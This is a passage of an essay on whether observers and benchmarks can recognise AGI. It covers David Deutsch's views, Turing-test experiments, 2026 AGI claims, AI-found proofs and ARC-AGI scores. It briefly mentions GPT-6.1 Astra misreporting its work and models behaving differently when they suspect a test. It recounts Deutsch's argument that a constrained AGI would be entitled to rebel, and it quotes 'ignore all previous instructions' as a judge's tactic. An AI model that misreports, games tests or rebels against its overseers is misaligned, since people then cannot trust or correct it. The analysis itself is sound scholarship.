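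Passing such tests proves less than failing them. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the earlier GPT-6 Astra model and its risks, to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. If a model gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean a thousand failures in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

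Deutsch could accept nearly all of this for GPT-6.1 Astra. He would presumably not regard it as a person, so in his view the tests wronged nobody, and he has no objection to narrowing the behaviour of an ordinary AI. His view would conflict with such testing if the system were an AGI. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether the model stayed within what a user had authorised. That is a kind of obedience, and Deutsch thinks that a thinker must be able to disobey. GPT-6.1 Astra's misreporting of its work is not the disobedience he has in mind, since it is hardly independent thought. But developers who trained every new model to stay within its instructions might also remove whatever would have let one of them refuse a bad instruction for a good reason.

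### Free people in an open society

Deutsch would respond to the fear of dangerous AGIs by making them free. He accepts that they could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". But he thinks that an AGI forced by its makers to serve a fixed purpose would be morally entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some would. He would give AGIs full human rights and the same cultural membership as humans in an open society, whose members choose their own rewards. He argues that fear of punishment is not the main reason people in such societies keep their promises, and that there is no reason to suppose AGIs brought up among them would be different.

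Deutsch thinks the law would still work on AGIs that did turn to crime. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that nobody could punish an AGI, because software is in effect immortal. Deutsch replies that a court could fine an AGI and so reduce its access to hardware, and that an AGI which copied itself to escape punishment would have to share its possessions with the copy. He also doesn't expect AGIs to outgrow human understanding. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he says that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

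This answer applies only to people. A system like GPT-6.1 Astra has no rights to respect and no upbringing that could make it a decent citizen, so the freedom Deutsch recommends would not make it safer. He also gives developers no way to tell when a system has become a person. If they deny rights to a real person, they will be doing what he calls "the epitome of evil", but if they grant rights to a program that only imitates one, they may lose the power to switch off a dangerous machine.

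Open societies also test their free members. A surgeon has full human rights but may not operate until she has passed her examinations. Similarly, an AGI could be a citizen and still have to show that it was competent and honest before it took control of a power station. Deutsch's account of freedom does not seem to rule this out, as long as the AGI could choose not to apply.

Copying is a harder problem, which he raises himself. He says one exceptionally creative person who turned to evil could do enormous harm. He also asks what would happen if a rogue programmer created billions of AGIs, all with rights and perhaps with votes, but he does not answer the question. Human societies have had time to adapt to new members because children arrive one at a time and take years to grow up, but a society of AGIs might not have that time.

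Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?*, a short reply to Deutsch, raises the possibility of constraining AGIs no more tightly than nature constrains humans, most of whom consider themselves free although they did not choose their drives for sex and status. A developer might therefore give an AGI a strong dislike of deceiving people, and test for it, without enslaving the AGI. Deutsch told Patel that people may be born with some of their mental software but can still change it, so he might accept this if the AGI could criticise and overcome the dislike. But then the dislike would not guarantee anyone's safety, and making it impossible to overcome would impose the kind of constraint he objects to.

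### Four questions of fact

No experiment can settle whether an AGI would be a person with rights, but evidence can help answer the other disputed questions: whether observers can recognise general intelligence, whether high scores correlate with general ability, whether testing harms human learners, and whether using tests during development makes AI systems worse, or only better at passing the tests.

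## Can observers tell? Imitation-game experiments and the AGI claims of 2026

Researchers can't easily study directly whether observers can recognise general intelligence, because people don't agree on which systems have it. The imitation game tests a simpler skill, telling a person from a machine. Researchers know which witness is which, so they can count the observers' mistakes.

### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

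In 1966, Weizenbaum described his experiment with ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist, as a "striking form of Turing's test". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) recounts that pioneers such as McCarthy and Minsky saw Turing's proposal as a definition of what AI should achieve and never considered holding the contest. Practical contests became common only in the 1990s, after the American businessman Hugh Loebner began offering a prize.

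The best-known claim of success came from an event at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. After five-minute conversations, ten of the thirty judges took a program called Eugene Goostman for a human. Its programmers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a foreign language, which gave judges a reason to excuse its odd grammar and its ignorance. The organisers announced that it had passed the test because it had fooled more than 30 per cent of the judges. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing gave that figure as a forecast, not as a pass mark.

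### The three-party experiment

In the two-person version of the game, a judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used a three-person version, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is human. This is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it with a real person instead of with her idea of one, and she knows that exactly one of the two is human. In earlier three-person games with older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

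Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge. The judge exchanged messages with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human, how confident she was and why. The machines' replies arrived after a delay that imitated the time a person needs to read, think and type. The final analysis covered 1,023 games, and the median game contained eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

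The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1. All three models received a basic prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and supplied recent news. In other games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona, which told them to behave like an introverted nineteen-year-old who liked video games and internet culture, keep most replies under five words, use some slang and never end a sentence with a full stop. The researchers chose this persona because it did best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models.

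The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine 50 per cent of the time.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
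| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The experiment included ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. They identified the human in 77 per cent of the games against ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing. But ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 without its persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The judges did worse than guessing against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Someone who saw only their verdicts and always chose the opposite would have identified the machine in 73 per cent of games. The judges were therefore picking up a real difference between the witnesses and misinterpreting it, rather than failing to tell them apart. On Deutsch's account, observers recognise a person by finding the best explanation of what they see, so the judges' mistake was in how they explained the difference.

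The persona also makes it harder to use the game as a measure of intelligence. It raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36 to 73 per cent without changing the model. A few paragraphs about slang and punctuation did not make GPT-4.5 more intelligent, and they even included an instruction not to pretend to have "expansive world knowledge".

Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine wins only by seeming more human than the real person beside it. The results partly support them. Llama did as well as GPT-4.5 without a persona but reached only 56 per cent with the same persona, so GPT-4.5 must have been better at playing the part. But playing a part well is a particular skill, and Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system is, not its intelligence directly.

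### How the judges went wrong

Turing imagined questions about sonnets, chess and arithmetic. In 61 per cent of games, the judges made small talk, for example about the witnesses' jobs or their day, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings and experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Judges most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typing error, or on how smoothly the conversation went. Some could give no reason beyond a feeling.

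One judge was 87 per cent confident that GPT-4.5 was the person because it "had human vibes", while the real person "had human imitation vibes". Another was just as confident that ELIZA was the person, explaining "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile", apparently about the real person. Several judges chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic. They presumably expected an AI to be polite and helpful, like the chatbots they knew.

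Judges who decided that a witness was human because it did not know something were right more often than most. Turing had foreseen this in 1950, when he had his imaginary machine give a wrong answer to a sum. Looking for ignorance is a sensible way to find the human, but an observer looking for general intelligence would be foolish to prefer the witness who knows less.

The most accurate judges said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a language model abandon its role. Both methods draw on some knowledge of how these models work, and to that extent these judges relied more on understanding the machine than on getting to know the witness.

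Neither frequent chatbot users nor people who said they knew a lot about language models were reliably better judges in both groups. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary users gradually learn to recognise a machine. It is weaker evidence about specialists, because Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts in AI or psychology. They suggest recruiting such experts in future, running longer games and rewarding correct verdicts.

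Five minutes is also very little time to get to know someone. The brother who knew his sister could drive had ridden with her for months. The experiment shows that a brief typed conversation is a poor way to tell a person from a machine, but it didn't test what somebody could learn by working with the machine for a year.

Other versions of the game also show that judges can often identify their partner but make many mistakes. *Who are you?* describes a two-person game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of games against a machine. In an earlier two-person study by Jones and Bergen, judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human about half the time and recognised real people as human only 66 per cent of the time.

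Passing is harder for a machine when it has to speak. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, found that people correctly classified 84 per cent of the conversations between a human and a machine, and 73 per cent of conversations overall. An unnatural voice is weak evidence about a machine's intelligence, which is why Turing had the witnesses type.

The same study tried nine AI models as judges. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, and the best was right 63 per cent of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has since turned 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations into a fixed benchmark for automated judges. A judge that did well on it would have learned to spot the language models of 2024 and 2025, but it would be far from the thinking judge Deutsch has in mind. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) makes the game symmetric, with several people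 and several AI systems taking part.

### Many observers and one model

In September 2026, many well-informed people gave their opinions of the same system within a few days of each other. Unlike Turing's judges, they knew it was a machine and could question it for as long as they liked. But they had no common definition of AGI, and some had money at stake.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the claim with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work. Brockman was less definite, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and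 a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in a report in The New Stack cited by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. By asking users to judge for themselves without giving them a criterion, Brockman in effect assumed that people will know an AGI when they see one.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had also said so in March, but by an unusual standard that the podcaster Lex Fridman had put to him, an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to be worth a billion dollars (Fortune, 2026). In August Huang told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. His September post gave no definition of AGI.

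| Observer | Verdict | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Personally thinks AGI is here | None stated |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, March 2026 | AGI is here | An AI that can build a billion-dollar company |
| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | AGI is here | None stated |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | AGI came with the first large language models | An open-ended range of tasks |
| Ben Goertzel, SingularityNET Foundation | Something is missing | Creativity |
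| Joscha Bach, California Institute for Machine Consciousness | Not yet | Learning well from little data and computing power |
| ARC Prize | Does not claim that Astra is AGI | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Huang offered no evidence | At least eight of ten set tasks |

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, had argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He says a model can't predict the next word well without learning a great deal about the world. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess,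 but he argues that language and other abilities are not cleanly separate in language models. In his view, the first language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

Bach's standard is a system that reasons better than a person despite having read far less. Nobody could discover how much a model has read by chatting with it, so conversation alone cannot show whether a system meets that standard.

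Goertzel had used Astra and found that it only did faster what he could already do himself. He thought it still lacked a creative spark. But what he learned depended on what he asked it to do, and someone who gives a capable assistant only routine work may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it can do nothing else. According to Fried, Astra had also helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, a task very few users would think to request.

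Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining that there was "no evidence and no definitions" and that a scientific question was being taken over "by corporate fiat". He pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet. AGI Society explains that the two had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of changing the standard. Marcus had helped to develop the ten-domain battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is modelled on a well-educated adult, but then relied on a list that includes abilities closer to superintelligence. The complaint has some merit. The list includes writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries, which hardly anyone can do, so a machine could fail at both and still be as general as an ordinary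 adult. However, this does not support Huang's claim, because he had given no standard that anyone could check.

### The argument in Nature

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published the fullest recent defence of the view that AGI is already here, a comment in Nature titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four contributors were two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They wrote that some artificial systems are generally intelligent by "reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their central claim that this conclusion is "straightforward" once people clear away confusions, compare machines and humans fairly and avoid bias in favour of humans.

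A critic who dismisses a model because it makes silly mistakes should ask whether the same argument would disqualify most people.

One critic replied that the comment was unfair in a different way, because it judges humans and language models only by their outputs. The critic argues that people formed their concept of intelligence by observing humans, whose minds nobody fully understands, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. They conclude that the two cases differ even when the outputs are equal.

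Block's lookup machine supports part of this reply, since it shows that how a system produces its answers can matter. But knowing a model's training objective tells us little about what the model has learned to do to meet it, just as knowing what natural selection favours does not reveal how a physicist thinks. The critic would need to show that the processes inside a language model resemble Block's table more than they resemble thinking. Saying that the model is "predicting the next word" does not show this, because a predictor could work either way.

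### Who gains from the claim

Brockman was launching a product, and Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. In his post, Huang mentioned more than 100,000 of these chips and promised that 400,000 more would soon be in use. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and held $99 billion of shares in its customers.

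The doubters have interests too, though smaller ones. Marcus had a bet on the subject, and ARC Prize designs new benchmarks, which would be less needed if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas works for one of OpenAI's competitors, so his view that AGI came years ago does not obviously help his employer.

These interests make observers' claims weaker evidence, though they don't make the claims wrong. If Huang would have welcomed Astra in much the same terms whether or not it was general, his announcement is almost no evidence that it is. An admission against a speaker's interest would be stronger evidence. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for extreme caution and said that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. That is some evidence that he took the models' abilities seriously, but he was writing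 about danger, and a system can be dangerous without being general.

Investors also have a reason to judge correctly, because they lose money if they are wrong. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the market did not react to the announcement. Economists told her that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, it should show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. Rates should rise because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to borrow. However, this tests expected growth, and a machine with the breadth of a five-year-old could be general without affecting interest rates.

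### Recognition by contract

OpenAI and Microsoft once needed an official answer to whether AGI had been reached, because large sums depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for such a contract. According to documents The Information reported on in 2024, the companies had agreed that OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

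Profit is far easier to measure than generality, but it doesn't show how general a system is. A narrow system that did one valuable job for every company in the world might earn $100 billion, and a broadly capable one might earn nothing because its owner gave it away.

In October 2025 the companies changed the method, requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Under the terms described in OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel agreed. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud service's exclusivity for some products, would also last until AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 regardless, and would include models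 made after AGI.

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. The panel was a sensible way to deal with this conflict of interest, but its members would still need a definition of AGI. The announcement did not say who the experts would be, what evidence they would examine or which standard they would apply. A panel of Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Marcus would probably have disagreed about Astra, however honest and independent its members were.

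The companies gave up the idea six months later, in a revised agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

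The two companies with the most money at stake thus chose to rely on fixed dates rather than on anyone's ability to recognise AGI. That is modest evidence that the concept was too uncertain for business, though they may also have wanted a simpler agreement for other reasons. The change also meant that Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era in September without anyone having to check the claim. Five months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel.

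### The discoveries of autumn 2026

Deutsch accepted that Altman's imaginary GPT-8 would be convincing if it solved a deep problem and explained why it had chosen that problem. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems more than once met the first part of a similar standard in mathematics.

In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with the proof. An observer who hears that "OpenAI's AI" has solved a famous problem may assume that a single system did all the work.

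In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the worst cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The refutation is an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its internal models had found the core algorithm with no human input.

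In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that an internal model found a counterexample, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

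One of Deutsch's questions is who created the knowledge in a system's output. These results answer it better than any conversation could, because nobody had the answers, so the designers can't have written them in. Block's explanation of his machine's clever replies, that the programmers thought of everything first, therefore does not apply. The algorithm for 3-SAT also contained an idea that people could understand and use. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

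New knowledge alone does not prove generality, however. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. EQP derived one equation from another until it reached the one it needed, and it could do nothing else. The recent discoveries are better evidence of generality to the extent that the systems that made them can also do many unrelated things. Outsiders can judge this only if the company lets them use the system that made the discovery, not just a public model with a similar name.

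The case is much weaker on the second half of the standard, the choice of problem. The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis around 1999. Mathematicians had been asking about invariant subspaces for decades, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for the Navier–Stokes problem since 2000. People had decided that these problems were important before anyone or anything selected them in 2026. Finding an algorithm "with no human input" also doesn't show that the system decided the algorithm was worth looking for.

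Deutsch could still accept a system that chose an old problem for its own reasons. Andrew Wiles did not invent Fermat's Last Theorem, but he could explain why it had fascinated him since he was ten. A proof does not explain why anyone wanted to solve the problem. Even if a model generated a plausible account of its curiosity, an outsider would need records of its instructions to check whether the account was true.

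A research student who solves a problem her supervisor gave her is still a general intelligence. The absence of a free choice in these cases means they fall short of the proof Deutsch accepted from Altman, but it is not evidence that the systems lack generality.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing a system by training it only on what people knew before Einstein's papers of 1905 and seeing whether it could reach his results, such as special relativity. Physicists already understand these results, so they could judge the system's reasoning without waiting years for experiments. If the training data really included nothing from after that cutoff, the system could not have copied the theory from a textbook.

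The examiner could easily give too much away. Asking what follows if every observer measures the same speed of light would reveal one of special relativity's two postulates. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had also worked out much of the mathematics by then, so a system might reproduce the equations without Einstein's new understanding of time. A fairer examiner would supply the physics journals without asking about light, which would also test whether the system could identify a problem without being prompted. Einstein had wondered since he was sixteen what he would see if he chased a beam of light.

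If a model trained only on text from before 1905 failed to arrive at relativity, the failure would be hard to interpret, because far less such text survives than developers use to train a modern model, and nearly every physicist of the time also failed. Success would be impressive only if it came within the first few attempts. If developers trained fifty versions and kept the one that arrived at relativity, they would have used their own knowledge of the answer to choose it.

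### A vague border or a hidden quality

One explanation of the disagreement over Astra is that "AGI" has no sharp border. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the question to a long drive. A family driving from Edinburgh to London agrees for most of the day that they have not arrived. On the outskirts, one passenger says they are in London because the buses are red, and another says they are not because there are still fields. Neither is mistaken about the road, and looking more closely would not settle the disagreement, but they will agree again an hour later when they are clearly in London.

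If this is right, people could recognise an AGI in clear cases and still disagree in 2026, just as they can recognise a heap of sand without knowing how many grains make one. Deutsch can't easily use this defence, because he suspects that a single missing idea separates AI from AGI. On his view, the border should be fairly sharp, whether or not observers notice when a system crosses it.

The city comparison fits Brockman's "gray, fuzzy thing" better than it fits the whole range of opinion. Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI arrived with models that could barely hold a conversation, while Bach is waiting for one that learns from much less than those models did. They are using different criteria for AGI, rather than disagreeing about where the same city begins, and one criterion could be met long before the other. Aguilera Briones reached different verdicts from the same evidence by changing the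 definition, so differences of this kind are enough to produce much of what happened in September.

The other explanation is that observers cannot see what matters. The imitation game offers the best evidence for this. The question "which witness is human?" has a definite answer, yet judges got it wrong in nearly three out of four games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, so vagueness can't explain their errors. But the judges were looking for a human, and an observer looking for general intelligence might use better clues, such as whether the system can do a kind of work that is new to it.

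Both explanations probably apply, to different parts of the dispute. Brockman and Marcus would disagree less if they adopted one definition. A shared definition would not settle Bach's doubt, which depends on how much data and practice a model needs to learn something new, or Deutsch's, which depends on where the model's ideas and its choice of problem came from. Users cannot learn either from an ordinary conversation. A developer can look for the answers in its training records, and an outsider can investigate the first question by giving the model an unfamiliar task and counting how many attempts it needs.

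## Does a high test score show general ability? The ARC-AGI record

ARC-AGI (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) is a series of benchmarks that began with Chollet's 2019 paper. It is the longest-running attempt to test how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. Preparation should help little, because every task has its own rule and the tasks that decide the official score are secret. If a high score on any benchmark is good evidence of general ability, a high score on this one should be. By November 2026, the best AI systems had scored more than 95 per cent on all three versions.

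### A puzzle and a game

A task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grids contain green lines on a black background, and in the second grids some of the black cells have turned yellow. A solver might guess that cells next to green turn yellow, then notice several that stay black. A better guess is that yellow fills every area enclosed by green, even where the green cells touch only at their corners. The solver then has to colour every cell of a larger grid correctly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on such a task and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid but may require several rules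 in sequence.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nothing moves until she acts. Somebody playing the public game ls20 for the first time might proceed like this:

1. She presses some keys and finds that they move one small block through a maze.
2. She sees a bar shrink with each move. When it runs out she loses one of three lives, so she concludes that moves are limited.
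3. She moves the block onto an odd-looking tile, and a symbol in the corner of the screen turns.
4. She notices a similar symbol inside a box in the maze, and guesses that the two have to match.
5. She turns the first symbol until it matches, enters the box and wins the level.

Later levels combine this idea with new ones, such as tiles that change the symbol's colour. Random key presses would win the first level about once in 355 attempts. ARC Prize accepts that first levels are easy, but its general rule is that random play should win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

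Ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten finished every level. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts, with a median length of 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that somebody solved each game, not that any one person solved them all.

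The score depends on how many actions the AI system uses. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they used, and takes the number used by someone in the middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. If the baseline is *h* and the system uses *a* actions, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. With a baseline of 10, a system that uses 20 actions gets 25 per cent, and one that uses 100 gets 1 per cent. ARC Prize gives a little extra credit for beating the baseline, but caps each game at 100 per cent.

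Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matched the baseline on three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. If it had used twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10 per cent. Early levels deserve little weight because a model can win one without understanding the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models sometimes won a first level while misunderstanding the game, then confidently applied the wrong idea to the second.

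An ordinary person would score well below 100 per cent because of the squaring and the choice of baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A system could also finish every level of every game and still score less than 8 per cent if it used 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline.

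### How the three versions fell

In 2020 the winner of the first public contest solved about 20 per cent of the secret tasks. Its program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, which is clearly not general intelligence. Language models did worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that it took four years to get from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o, while models improved greatly at almost everything else. In the 2024 contest an entry reached 53.5 per cent by test-time training, which adjusts a model during the test using the examples in each task.

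In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. It was one of the first models that reasoned at length before answering. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase", though OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public tasks. The higher scores reflected a real change in what models could do, since the same kind of reasoning soon made them much more useful for programming.

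ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules, showed that o3's earlier result had settled little about its general ability. A month later, the released o3 scored about 3 per cent on a medium setting, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, while members of the public averaged 60 per cent. o3 could not yet apply what it had learned about coloured grids over several steps. The best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24 per cent, costing 20 cents a task, according to ARC Prize.

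By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent on the private tasks, and that three other teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. Their programs had to run on limited hardware without internet access, so they could not send the puzzles to a leading company's model.

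One of the less successful entries, a model with only 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. That is about twelve times o3's score from the year before, though on a different set of tasks. But o3 could also translate letters, write programs and explain tax law, while a model so small presumably can do little besides the puzzles. Ranking the two by their ARC-AGI-2 scores would therefore put the less general model first.

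ARC Prize suspected that larger models were benefiting from familiarity too. It found Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using the benchmark's own number code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train it on the solutions, so the secret tasks are no longer very unfamiliar, even though they remain secret.

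ARC-AGI-3 was meant to make the tasks unfamiliar again, with 110 private games and only 25 public ones. At its launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 per cent. The table shows later scores in per cent, with a column for each of two harnesses, which let a model remember different amounts.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
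| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

In March, the ARC-AGI-3 paper described highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovation as "still well outside our reach". Less than six months later, ARC Prize reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra did this partly by writing each game's mechanics as compact logical rules, in its own shorthand, and planning from them. This is closer to forming a theory than to recalling a pattern, though each game's designer already knew the rules.

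The score is based on moves and leaves out computing, and Astra looks less efficient when the cost of computing is included. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55 games in the set. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $14 a game, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### What the harnesses let Astra remember

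The harness that produced GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent score deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record would hold about forty screens, while a late level of one public game takes people about fifty moves.

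ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders cannot read. If the conversation becomes too long, this harness replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI argues that the standard arrangement understated its models' ability, because it trains them to rely on retained reasoning and sells them with that feature switched on. When it gave GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument rests on a principle in ARC Prize's own testing policy, which is to try to replicate the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI. The people tested in San Francisco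 could remember their plans from one key press to the next, while the standard arrangement did not let the model retain its reasoning.

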